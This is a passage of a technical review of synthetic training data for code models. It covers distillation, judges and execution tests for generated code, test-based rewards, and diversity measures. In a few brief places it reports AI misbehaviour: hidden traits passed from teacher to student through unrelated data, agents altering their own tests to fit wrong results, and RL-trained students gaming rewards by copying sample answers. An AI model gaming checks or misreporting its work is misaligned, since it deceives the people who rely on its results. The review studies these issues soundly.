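| LLaMA 2 7B | 6.04 | 6.16 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 6.44 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.00 | 6.13 |

REFINE-AF did better than ordinary Self-Instruct on 63% to 66% of the tasks, but the improvement was tiny. With only 5,000 instructions, LLaMA 2 13B did slightly worse with REFINE-AF.

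All these scores are also below the 6.8 GPT-3 scored without instruction tuning, and far below the 39.9 it scored with Self-Instruct. The students probably hadn't learned to stop after answering, since they did worst on tasks with short answers. LLaMA 2 7B scored 31.6 on correcting grammar, where the answers are whole sentences, but only 1.6 on deciding whether one statement follows from another, where one or two words are usually enough.

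The data seems better than these scores suggest. In an audit of 100 examples per model, 58% to 65% of the answers were acceptable, compared with 58% of GPT-3's answers in the original work. REFINE-AF also did better in blind ratings by Roy and colleagues on the 252 user-oriented instructions. However, the method is slow. Generating 15,000 instructions took about 20 days on one GPU.

### Whether students copy style or ability

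Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that distillation mostly copies style. Many people had thought in early 2023 that it would let open models catch up with ChatGPT cheaply. The researchers trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the trained models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

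On tests of knowledge and programming, however, students trained on the broad data did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Adding more data didn't help, but using a larger base model did. One student's answer to a question about machine learning had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors.

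Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. ChatGPT generated 6,000 examples modeled on ten factual questions with answers, and training on them brought LLaMA's accuracy on such questions close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation can transfer a specific skill, but that matching ChatGPT broadly would require an enormous and varied dataset or a better base model.

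Later results narrow the objection more than they refute it. Programming data is fairly specific, and tests check what code does, so style can't explain WizardCoder's gains or a student model outperforming Mixtral. Broad data can also improve skills if the instructions require them. WizardLM's student did far better at school mathematics than one trained on the original Alpaca instructions, even though ChatGPT answered both sets. Genetic-Instruct has since generated millions of examples, a scale that seemed impractical in 2023.

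Gudibande and colleagues still seem to be right about base models. In the Genetic-Instruct experiment, replacing Llama 3.1 with Qwen2.5 as the student raised the average score by 6 to 14 points, depending on the generator. Changing the student mattered about as much as switching from the worst generator to the best.

### Errors, biases and hidden traits

A student can learn its generator's mistakes along with its skills. If a generator regularly misuses a library function, the student will probably misuse it too, and a judge based on the same model may not flag the error. The same applies to social biases. A student that picks up ChatGPT's confident tone without its knowledge may state falsehoods more convincingly.

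A teacher model can pass some traits to a student through data that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a teacher model, told to be obsessed with cats, continued lists of numbers. Students trained on this data sometimes named the cat as their favourite animal. The data never mentioned cats, so filtering the examples for signs of the trait would remove nothing. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

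It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary instruction data. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student had different base models, so it would mainly be a risk when a model generates its own training data or learns from a model in the same family. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, which needs less compute than full training because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, students trained by updating all their parameters may be much less affected. More generally, safety screening does not catch all harmful training data.

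### Licences

The terms for a closed model may forbid some uses of its output. OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, and Taori and colleagues gave this as one reason for banning commercial use of Alpaca. A company that trains a product on such data therefore takes a legal risk even if the dataset is free to download. Majumdar and colleagues avoided closed models when they built Genetic-Instruct, but some open models' licences also restrict what people can do with the output.

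## Checking that generated code is correct

Generators often write wrong answers. In the Self-Instruct audit, 42% of the answers were unacceptable. Many teams that generate code therefore check it before training on it, but some checks are much stronger than others.

A small example helps to compare them. This function should return the median of a list of numbers:

```python
def median(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[len(nums) // 2]
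```

A generated median function sorts the numbers and returns the middle one. For [3, 1, 2] it correctly returns 2. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, but the correct result is 2.5, because the median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two.

### Four kinds of check

The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest. The last column gives the methods whose strongest check is the one in that row.

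| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost per example | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rules | Apologies, empty or repeated text | Nearly all errors in code | Almost nothing | Self-Instruct, Code Alpaca, Evol-Instruct, OSS-Instruct |
| Parsing | Broken syntax, much truncated code | Crashes, wrong results | Almost nothing | None |
| Model judge | Wrong approaches, some bugs | Subtle bugs, mistakes the judge would make too | One more model call | Genetic-Instruct, Inverse-Instruct |
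| Execution against tests | Crashes and wrong results on the tested inputs | Errors on other inputs, errors in the tests | Writing tests and running code, often for several solutions | SelfCodeAlign, EpiCoder, KodCode, X-Coder |

Surface rules check only the text. Evol-Instruct, for example, discards short answers that contain "sorry". The median function and almost any other wrong program would pass any such rule.

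A parser checks whether code follows the grammar of its language. It would reject the median function if a bracket were missing, but would accept it with "sort" in place of "sorted", even though Python has no standalone function called sort and the program would crash. A type checker finds many such errors without running the code. *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) uses a type checker called Pyright, but only on the real functions it starts from.

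A model judge might catch the mistake with even-length lists, as a careful programmer would, but it might also miss it or reject correct code that looks unfamiliar.

Running the code shows for certain what it does with a particular input. Any test would expose the "sort" error, but only a test with an even number of values and the right expected result would expose the error in the median. The code also has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no damage. Testing takes a lot of computation when every problem gets several solutions and many tests. For *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 1.6 million solutions for 200,000 problems and ran programs about 24 million times, or 120 times per problem.

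### The Genetic-Instruct judge

Genetic-Instruct parses each solution and then relies on a judge. The judge sees the instruction, the solution and a few example judgments. Its prompt lists four criteria:

1. The answer contains a code solution, in any programming language.
2. The code would run without error, given the right libraries and correct inputs.
3. The code seems to answer the question, if someone uses it correctly.
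4. The solution is elegant and does not seem overly complicated.

The prompt tells the judge to look only at the core logic, give an explanation in fewer than 30 words, and then answer yes or no.

To apply the second criterion, the model must predict what would happen if the code ran, and models of the kind used to build these datasets often predict wrongly. In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder correctly predicted the output of 61% of short Python functions, and the 32-billion-parameter version predicted 78%. Predicting whether code will crash is easier than predicting its exact output, but 30 words leave little room to trace a program step by step.

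The fourth criterion has little to do with correctness. Hard problems may need long, ugly solutions, so preferring elegant code could remove some of the most useful examples.

Majumdar and colleagues name several obstacles to running code, such as missing libraries and language constraints. These are real obstacles for code like a function from a bank's payment system, but they seem less serious for Genetic-Instruct's own data, which was generated from 512 interview problems that probably need little beyond standard Python. Nine months later, a team at NVIDIA with some of the same members used the same method to generate 5 million problems and ran the solutions.

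Majumdar and colleagues don't report how often the judge is right, but an invented example shows how much even a fairly good judge would leave behind. Suppose that a share p of the solutions is right, and that the judge accepts a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are right is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 60% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, the judge keeps 540 correct and 120 wrong ones, and discards 60 correct ones. The share of kept solutions that are correct is therefore 540 / (540 + 120), or 82%.

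The result depends heavily on p. If the problems are harder and only 20% of solutions are right, filtering with the same judge leaves a dataset in which 43% of solutions are right.

### SelfCodeAlign

In October 2024, Wei, Cassano and colleagues published a method in which a model without instruction tuning writes its own tasks, answers and tests. It works as follows:

1. Collect real functions. The program starts with 5 million documented Python functions from openly licensed code. It keeps 250,000 after removing those with type errors or poor documentation, near-duplicates and benchmark problems.
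2. Extract concepts. The model reads a function and lists the programming ideas in it, such as pattern matching or converting between data types.
3. Write a task. The model gets the concepts, a randomly chosen difficulty, and a randomly chosen form (a function, a class or a whole program).
4. Write answers with tests. The model answers each task several times and writes tests to go with each answer.
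5. Run the tests. A sandbox runs each answer against its own tests, and the program drops the answers that fail.
6. Choose one of the passing answers to each task at random.

The prompts for steps 2 and 3 draw on 21 carefully designed examples, because an untuned model might not follow bare instructions.

When the model wrote tasks directly from the functions instead of from the concepts, the student solved nine fewer HumanEval+ problems. Wei, Cassano and colleagues suggest that a raw function in the prompt distracts the model because such prompts are unlike anything in its pretraining data.

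They used CodeQwen1.5-7B as both generator and student. Training on 74,000 of its own examples raised its HumanEval+ score from 45.7% to 67.1%.

To measure what the execution filter adds, they ran a smaller version of the procedure and changed only how they chose the answers:

| Training answers | Examples | HumanEval+ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.7% | 75 |
| Only failing answers | 15,600 | 57.9% | 95 |
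| Random answers | 15,600 | 61.6% | 101 |
| Random answers | 27,700 | 61.6% | 101 |
| Only passing answers | 15,600 | 65.2% | 107 |

Filtering raises the score by six problems, which could be chance on its own. But the scores rise in the expected order, and the 12-problem gap between training on failing answers and training on passing ones is less likely to be chance. Adding 12,000 more unfiltered examples didn't raise the score.

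Even so, most of the improvement doesn't depend on the filter. Only 24% of the randomly chosen answers passed their tests, yet training on them helped the student solve 26 more problems. Training only on answers that failed still raised the number solved by 20. Some of those answers must have been correct but had faulty tests. The rest may still have taught the student how to respond to a request, as Self-Instruct's flawed answers seem to have done.

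### Mistakes that tests and solutions share

A model that writes both a solution and its tests can make the same mistake in each. If it believes that the median of an even-length list is the upper of the two middle values, it may write this test for the function above:

```python
assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3
```

If a function and its test contain the same misunderstanding, the function passes and the error enters the training data as verified code. The test would also reject a correct function. Such tests are much better at catching slips than misunderstandings. For example, a misspelled name in the solution would still make it crash.

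As with HumanEval's original tests, a pass may also mean only that the tests are too weak to reveal an error.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 attempts in which AI agents wrote and tested programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate quantities such as the stress in a beam. All 249 programs failed an independent evaluation. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the agent's reference calculations shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In 11, the agent's tests allowed such large deviations that they missed meaningful numerical errors. In another 30, the agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to accommodate a discrepancy. The most common failures included leaving out relevant cases. Because the study looks only at programs that were wrong, these figures don't show how often an agent's own tests work.

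### OpenCodeInstruct

Ahmad and colleagues collected evidence on judges and tests when they built OpenCodeInstruct in April 2025. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote a solution to each problem and then ten tests for it. The same model scored each solution from 1 to 5 on whether it met the requirements, whether its logic was correct, and whether it handled unusual inputs.

Ahmad and colleagues didn't use these results to reject anything. All 5 million examples stayed in the dataset, with their test results and scores attached. To see what filtering would have done, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on four selections of 500,000 examples:

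| Selection | Tests passed | Average judge score | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.4% | 4.42 | 77.8% | 70.1% |
| Failed every test | 0% | 4.22 | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Passed every test | 100% | 4.53 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| Top score from the judge | 77.4% | 5.00 | 80.5% | 71.4% |

Selecting solutions that passed every test helped the student solve about one more problem on each benchmark than random selection did, while selecting by the judge's score helped it solve four or five more. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the judge is the better filter for their data, but differences this small are weak evidence.

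OpenCodeInstruct attributes the weak effect of its tests to having only one solution per problem. Rejecting that solution means losing the problem too, even if only the tests were wrong, whereas SelfCodeAlign writes several answers per task and can choose one that passes. Another likely reason is that the random examples already passed 72% of their tests, compared with SelfCodeAlign's 24%, so the filter had less to improve.

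The judge gave solutions that failed every test an average score of 4.22 out of 5, only slightly below the 4.53 it gave solutions that passed them all. The judge is probably somewhat too generous, and some of the failing solutions are probably correct. Ahmad and colleagues think that the model tends to rate its own solutions highly, and they also attribute many of the complete failures to incorrect tests and timeouts.

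### KodCode

*KodCode* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) describes a stricter use of tests. GPT-4o writes a solution and an average of about 7.5 tests for each problem. The pipeline keeps a problem only if the solution passes and the tests have full branch coverage, meaning that they make the solution take both paths at every "if".

Coverage shows which parts of the existing code no test has run, so it can't detect a missing case. The median function lacks the special case for even-length lists, but it has no branches, so a single test with [3, 1, 2] gives full coverage without exposing the error.

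If a solution fails, GPT-4o tries again, up to ten times. It also writes new tests each time, because a wrong test would otherwise make every later attempt fail. The new tests need at least as much branch coverage as the old ones, to stop them from becoming easier. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the average share of problems kept by more than 20 percentage points, and allowing ten added about 4 more.

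Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong solution will pass its tests. Suppose each attempt at a badly worded question has a 3% chance of producing both a wrong solution and tests that accept it. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%.

Xu, Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on problems with existing tests. On 90 MBPP problems, 80 solutions passed GPT-4o's tests, and 78 of these were correct according to the human-written tests and a manual review of borderline cases. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent problems from programming competitions, only 190 of 381 solutions passed GPT-4o's tests, but 189 of those were correct.

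The accepted solutions were therefore very reliable, but half of the harder problems were lost. The error rate is probably higher for generated problems, because people had already made sure that the benchmark problems had answers.

The procedure left 279,000 problems. A model then rewrote many of them as functions to complete, which brought the total to 447,000. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered each problem three times, and the program kept only the answers that passed the tests. Models trained on this data outperformed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on most benchmarks. This doesn't show how much the tests contributed, since the strength of the model that wrote the answers could also explain the result.

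### X-Coder

If one model's tests can repeat its own mistakes, an obvious remedy is to compare many solutions. *rStar-Coder*, from May 2025, already used a mutual-verification method to label solutions and tests together. Wu, Li and colleagues did something similar in January 2026 for problems in the style of programming competitions, with this procedure:

1. A model writes test inputs but no expected outputs.
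2. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, write eight candidate solutions.
3. The program runs every candidate on every input. The most common output for an input becomes the expected one.
4. The program divides the tests into two halves. On the first half, it picks the candidate that passes most, with larger inputs counting up to four times as much.
5. If the same candidate also does best on the second half, it becomes the official solution. Otherwise the program discards the problem.

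In symbols, if yᵢʲ is the output of candidate j for input i, the expected output ŷᵢ is the value of y that maximizes

Σⱼ 1[yᵢʲ = y]

where the bracket counts 1 if candidate j gave that output and 0 if it didn't.

Voting works because programs can be wrong in many ways, so independent errors rarely agree. It fails when many candidates make the same error. If five of eight candidates returned the upper middle value as the median, 3 would become the expected output for [1, 2, 3, 4], and the three correct candidates would count as wrong.

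On 500 problems with known answers, voting among eight DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave the right output 94.7% of the time. Using sixteen raised this only to 95.1%, presumably because solutions from the same model tend to share mistakes. In a separate comparison with four solutions, replacing two of the four DeepSeek-R1 solutions with two from a second model raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.6%.

Wu, Li and colleagues report an error rate of 7.85% for the solutions they selected, which is the average share of real tests that a solution failed. If a solution must pass every test to count as correct, 15% of them were wrong.

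They then had GPT-5 attempt the generated problems and dropped the 36.9% for which it passed none of the voted tests, assuming that most of these were ambiguous or incomplete. People checked 150 of the remaining problems and found that 90% were well defined, 87.3% had a correct solution, and 87.3% had correct expected outputs. Nearly all the wrong expected outputs were empty because the problem asked for a function without specifying printed output. A simple rule now removes these problems.

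They also report that when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the candidates, the selected solution passed all the voted tests for only 24% of problems, which is hard to reconcile with that check. For the other problems, the solution or at least one expected output must have been wrong, unless the program ran out of time or memory.

Verification still helped despite these flaws. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on 64,000 verified solutions averaged 53.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.0% for one trained on as many unverified solutions. The difference is about 17 of 268 problems, a larger effect than in SelfCodeAlign or OpenCodeInstruct. This may be because solutions to competition problems contain more errors to remove. LiveCodeBench is also much harder than HumanEval+.

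### Tests as rewards

Tests became more valuable as reinforcement learning spread, because they can supply the reward for a student model's own solutions. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* lists several datasets made for this purpose. One of them, SYNTHETIC-2, has more than 4 million worked solutions in programming, mathematics and logic, with an automatic check for every task.

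Wu, Li and colleagues use this reward for a program:

- −2 if there is no code or it doesn't compile;
- 5 × (tests passed) / (total tests) otherwise.

The student writes eight solutions to the same problem, and the training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

A wrong test does more harm here than in a filter. Suppose the median problem has ten tests, nine with odd-length lists and one that wrongly expects 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. A correct program passes nine and scores 4.5, while the faulty function passes all ten and scores 5. Each time the student trains on the problem, training pushes it towards the faulty function.

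A test that no program can pass is a less harmful error, because it lowers all eight rewards equally and leaves their order unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues make this argument about their own labelling errors but acknowledge that it doesn't cover errors that favour some solutions over others. They therefore save their more strongly verified problems for reinforcement learning and accept more doubtful ones for instruction tuning.

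Reinforcement learning on 40,000 of their problems raised the LiveCodeBench scores of all the student models they tried by 2.6 to 5.1 points. It may also have encouraged shortcuts. In 60 of 700 inspected solutions, the trained student had used one, usually by copying the sample answers from the problem statement into the program. All but one of these 60 solutions failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

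ExecVerify avoids wrong tests in its first stage by having the student predict what a finished program will do, including which line runs next and what value a variable will have. The Python interpreter supplies the right answers, so Tang and colleagues only had to remove programs that crashed, ran too long or produced too much output, which eliminated 18% of their examples. They still had to rely on tests when they later trained the student to write programs.

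### EvolveCoder

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, address weak tests. Their method, published in March 2026, repeatedly looks for inputs that existing solutions handle differently or get wrong. It starts with problems from five public collections, which GPT-4.1-mini rewrites to be harder, with about 20 tests each. Eight models then write eight solutions apiece, and the program runs all 64 against every test. Each round adds tests in two ways:

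- A model sees the two best solutions and three that disagree strongly with one another, along with their results. It writes tests for cases where they are likely to fail.
- A model sees five solutions that pass and fail almost the same tests. It writes new tests that at least one of them should pass and at least one should fail.

The second way would suit the median problem well. A correct solution and the faulty one return the same result for every odd-length list, so the model would have to find an even-length list to tell them apart. But a test that separates them can still have the wrong expected output. If the expected output for [1, 2, 3, 4] is 3, the faulty solution passes and the correct one fails.

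The program removes tests that fewer than 10% of the solutions pass, since such tests are probably wrong. With 64 solutions, this also removes a correct test of a difficult case that only six solutions handle. A wrong test stays in if at least seven solutions share its error. The program also removes problems with fewer than five good tests. It removes problems that more than 60 of the 64 solutions solve perfectly, because a student model learns nothing when all its attempts get the same reward.

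After three rounds, the average number of tests per problem had grown from 10.8 to 35.0, and the share of solutions that passed all the tests had fallen from 43.8% to 31.2%. Wrong tests would lower that share too, so the effect on a student is better evidence. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on the data from each stage:

| Training data | Problems | Average benchmark score |
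|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.8 |
| Before strengthening | 18,803 | 46.6 |
| After round 1 | 20,867 | 47.2 |
| After round 2 | 21,412 | 48.5 |
| After round 3 | 21,642 | 49.0 |

The three rounds of strengthening added 2.4 points, more than the original tests did. If most of the new tests had been wrong, the student would probably not have kept improving. But the number of problems also rose by 15%, which may explain part of the gain. Ruan and colleagues say that nothing guarantees that their problems or tests are correct.

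### The problems that filtering removes

Hard problems fail checks more often than easy ones, whether or not anything is wrong with them. KodCode's figures show this clearly. These are the shares of questions for which GPT-4o failed all ten attempts, by the source of the question:

| Source | Lost |
|---|---|
| Simple requests for a Python function | 4.4% |
| LeetCode-style interview questions | 25.5% |
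| Questions based on library documentation | 45.0% |
| Questions modelled on the competition site Codeforces | 51.4% |
| Questions modelled on the Code Contests collection | 56.6% |

Xu, Liu and colleagues assume that the lost questions are probably flawed. Many must be, because a long competition problem has more room for contradictions than a request to count the vowels in a word. But GPT-4o also failed its own check on half of the LiveCodeBench problems, which came from real competitions and so were probably not flawed.

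SelfCodeAlign seems to have lost about 44% of its tasks in the filtering experiment, since only 15,600 of 27,700 got a passing answer. Its generator was much weaker than GPT-4o, so a better model could probably have solved some of the lost tasks.

The same thing happens to individual tests. *CodeScaler* (February 2026) notes that difficult and adversarial tests often fail mutual verification because the solutions produce different results on them. These tests are the most likely to expose a subtle error.

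Agreement also works badly for problems with several right answers, such as finding two numbers that sum to a target when more than one pair does. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a test input only if a large majority of reference solutions agree on the output. The filter tends to discard such problems, among others. A small program that checks whether the two numbers sum to the target would prevent this, but someone has to write a different checker for each problem.

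## Measuring diversity and removing duplicates and leaked test problems

A dataset can pass every correctness check and still repeat the same few exercises thousands of times. It can also contain the problems that researchers later use to test the student model, which makes the scores unreliable. Both faults are hard to detect because two instructions can describe the same task in different words.

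### Wording, topic and method

Researchers use "diversity" for at least three properties. Instructions can differ in their wording, in their topic, and in the skills or solution method they call for. Some invented variations on the problem "Find two numbers in a list that sum to a target" show that these can change separately:

| New instruction | Wording | Topic | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a pair of values that adds up to a given total | Different | Same | Same |
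| Choose two groceries whose prices use up a gift card exactly | Different | Different | Same |
| Find two numbers in a sorted list that sum to a target, using constant extra memory | Similar | Same | Different |

For a student learning to program, the method probably matters most, but it is also the hardest of the three to measure.

*Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) cites a finding by Guo and colleagues (2024) that instruction tuning makes a model's vocabulary more varied but its sentence structures and meanings less varied. Data from a tuned generator could therefore look diverse when measured by vocabulary while covering fewer ideas.

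### Verbs, clusters and labels

Wang and colleagues measured the diversity of the Self-Instruct data by extracting each instruction's main verb and its direct object, such as "write" and "story". The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, cover only 14% of the dataset. But about half of the instructions (26,559 of 52,445) have such a pair, and the rest are mostly questions or more complex sentences. The 80 pairs cover about 28% of the instructions that this method can classify.

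Verb counts are of little use for measuring the diversity of coding tasks. "Write a function" could introduce a task to reverse a string or one to schedule trains, and "write a function" and "create a program" count as different even if the exercise is the same.

Embeddings come closer to measuring topics. *WizardLM* computed an embedding of each instruction with BERT, an older language model, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, and divided them into 20 clusters. It concluded from the resulting plot that Evol-Instruct data covers more topics than ShareGPT or Alpaca, but gave no numerical measure. The plot is weak evidence, because t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts the distances between groups. The number of clusters isn't evidence of diversity either, since the researchers chose it.

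Later measurements partly contradict the plot. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, scored the diversity of 10,000-example samples from several datasets. On their own measure, ShareGPT scored 0.628, the WizardLM data 0.591 and Alpaca 0.572. ShareGPT also scored as more diverse than the WizardLM data on two of the three other measures they list for these samples.

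Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, turned such a plot into a number. They divided it into a grid of 200 by 200 cells and computed the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of instructions in cell i. An even spread over k cells gives log k, so a higher score means a wider or more even spread. Their own dataset, Infinity Instruct Subject, scored 5.02, compared with 4.98 for Magpie, another generated dataset, and 4.37 for Alpaca's instructions with answers from GPT-4. With natural logarithms, these scores correspond to about 152, 145 and 79 equally full cells, so the lead over Magpie is small.

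Any measure based on embeddings can miss that two problems have the same solution. The gift-card problem may well be embedded far from the original because it is about shopping, although the same program solves both. Such a measure may also place two problems about lists close together even if they need different algorithms.

Labels address this more directly. Du and colleagues had a model list the skills and knowledge that each instruction requires, which gave 21,378 distinct labels after cleaning. Labels can be used to separate "dynamic programming" from "sorting" whatever the story around the problem, but not to tell whether two "dynamic programming" problems have nearly the same solution. They also depend on the labelling model recognizing the skill.

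Another option is to compare solutions. *FrontierSmith* (2026) selects open-ended programming problems, which have no known best answer, by how much different solvers' approaches diverge. This measure would probably be less useful for ordinary exercises, where most solvers take the same approach.

### Which measures predict a better student

Yang and colleagues tested 11 existing measures by building 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each from the same collection, with different selection methods. They trained LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset, then repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on 25 datasets. The table shows how well some of the measures correlated with the students' scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

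| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary (two measures) | −0.27 and −0.30 | −0.30 and −0.31 |
| Even spread over clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Distance to the nearest other example | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Closeness of the whole collection to the selected examples | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| NovelSum, their own measure | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Measuring vocabulary variety did not help. Embedding-based measures did much better, but some worked for only one of the two student models.

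NovelSum adds up how much each example contributes. For example i, the contribution is

vᵢ = Σⱼ (1/rᵢⱼ) × √σⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the embeddings of examples i and j. The rank rᵢⱼ is 1 for the nearest neighbour of i, 2 for the next, and so on, which gives close neighbours the most weight. The factor σⱼ is larger where the full collection is dense. Yang and colleagues include it because examples of mathematics and code lie close together in embedding space but can differ substantially in content. For the same reason, it is risky to delete programming problems just because their embeddings are close.

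The correlation of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. Yang and colleagues report that the result depends heavily on the weights in the formula, which they tested on the LLaMA datasets. Some of the datasets also contain only 100 distinct examples, repeated many times, and such extreme cases can strengthen a correlation. The result for Qwen is better evidence. Both benchmarks test conversation and use GPT-4 as the judge, so the measures may rank differently for code.

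*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.973, between diversity and test accuracy for seven sets of school mathematics problems, each generated using a different share of the GSM8K training data as seeds. A student model trained on problems generated from all the seeds did better than one trained on the original problems. However, seven datasets are few, and using more GSM8K seeds may also make the generated problems more like the test problems.

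### Why new instructions become harder to find

Suppose a generator can write 10,000 different tasks and is equally likely to write any of them. When the pool contains 5,000 of these tasks, half of what the generator writes is a repeat. At 9,000, nine out of ten are repeats. Real generators start repeating themselves sooner because they are far more likely to write some tasks than others.

Sampling settings also affect diversity. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that a low temperature or a small top-p removes rare outputs. Self-Instruct used a small top-p of 0.5.

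Each instruction Self-Instruct accepts makes its word-overlap filter reject more of the later ones, including some that describe new tasks. The acceptance rate can therefore fall even while the generator is still producing new tasks.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) found in *SEDI-INSTRUCT* that Self-Instruct had to generate about 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, so it discarded 58%. The share it kept fell as the pool grew.

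Their remedy, SeDi-Instruct, has three parts:

1. Loosen the filter. It rejects an instruction only if its ROUGE-L score against an earlier one is above 0.85, instead of 0.7. This discards about 20% of the instructions.
2. Mix each training batch. The program sorts the instructions into 16 clusters and builds each batch of 16 from one instruction per cluster, so that similar instructions rarely appear in the same training step.
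3. Replace weak seeds. Each seed has a score, which is the share of instructions generated from it that passed the filter. Seeds with low scores make way for instructions from the batches that changed the student most during training.

For example, suppose a seed has led to 25 instructions, of which 21 passed. If its next prompt produces five more and four pass, its score falls from 21/25 = 0.84 to 25/30 = 0.83.

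SeDi-Instruct needed 36% fewer calls to the generator for 10,000 instructions. These are the scores of Llama-3-8B after training on data from each method:

| Test | Self-Instruct | SeDi-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (wins against GPT-4) | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| ARC (school science questions) | 67.7% | 69.3% |
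| Average | 46.1% | 46.9% |

Kim and colleagues describe this as a 5.2% improvement, although the average score rose by only 0.8 points. The 5.2% matches the average of the four relative gains, and most of it comes from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 4.6 to 5.4, a relative gain of 17%. The lower cost is a more convincing benefit than the higher scores.

Replacing low-scoring seeds could reduce the range of programming skills that the data covers. Kim and colleagues' examples of low-scoring seeds include a request for a list in ascending order and one for a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. The word-overlap filter tends to reject short programming tasks, so such seeds may score low even when they lead to new tasks.

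Comparing every pair also becomes impractical for large datasets. The 52,445 Self-Instruct instructions form about 1.4 billion pairs, while the 7.5 million Genetic-Instruct problems form about 28 trillion. Software that searches embeddings for near neighbours avoids most of these comparisons but can miss some duplicates.

### Five sources of variety

Filters can only remove repeats, so the variety itself has to come from somewhere else. The methods rely on different sources:

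| Source | Used in | What changes from prompt to prompt | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled examples | Self-Instruct | The mix of tasks shown | Tasks the generator seldom writes |
| Breadth prompt | Evol-Instruct | The instruction to replace with a rarer one | Domains absent from the seeds |
| Real code | OSS-Instruct | The code fragment | Subjects with little public code |
| Crossover | Genetic-Instruct | The mix of parents from a growing pool | Problems unlike those in the pool |
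| Labels | Infinity Instruct Subject | The rare skill or known weakness | Skills that have no label |

Including real code in each prompt adds new material from outside the model, a clear advantage over sampling, crossover and the breadth prompt. Majumdar and colleagues credit crossover with widening the range of topics in the data, but they report no measure of diversity, so their only evidence is that student models trained on the data did well.

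*InfoSynth* (2026) writes benchmark problems with the two operations of Genetic-Instruct, mutation and crossover, and adds a direct check for novelty. For each mutation, it generates an easy, a medium and a hard version, then keeps the two least similar to the seed and to everything generated so far. Problems whose solutions fail their tests are left out of the benchmark but can still serve as seeds, which preserves variety that a correctness filter would remove.

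Infinity Instruct Subject differs from the other methods because it measures what is missing before generating anything. Du and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. Label about 7 million existing instructions. The program merges labels with nearly the same meaning and drops any that occur fewer than 100 times.
2. Select about 1.2 million seeds. These include instructions with a label that occurs fewer than 200 times, instructions with more than four labels, and instructions whose answers a small model predicts badly or hardly learns from training.
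3. Rewrite the seeds with Evol-Instruct, and have a strong model judge the results.
4. Look for gaps. A student trained on the data answers a set of questions. A stronger model compares its answers with reference answers, identifies the missing knowledge or skills, and writes new instructions to teach them.

The result is about 1.5 million instructions. Dropping the rarest labels in step 1 removes noise, but it also means a skill with only 50 examples among 7 million can't count as rare in step 2.

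Llama-3-8B won 36.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on this data, and 8.5% after training on an Evol-Instruct dataset. The difference is unfair to Evol-Instruct because its dataset was a tenth of the size and came from an older model.

A smaller experiment by Du and colleagues is more informative because it held the amount of data constant. They compared subsets of 20,000 instructions that differed in coverage (how many cells of the grid they occupied) and depth (a combination of the number of labels and how badly the base model predicted the answers). Scores rose with both and seemed to depend more on coverage. However, the quality of the answers may have varied along with coverage and depth, so it could explain some of the gains.

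### Training repeatedly on generated data

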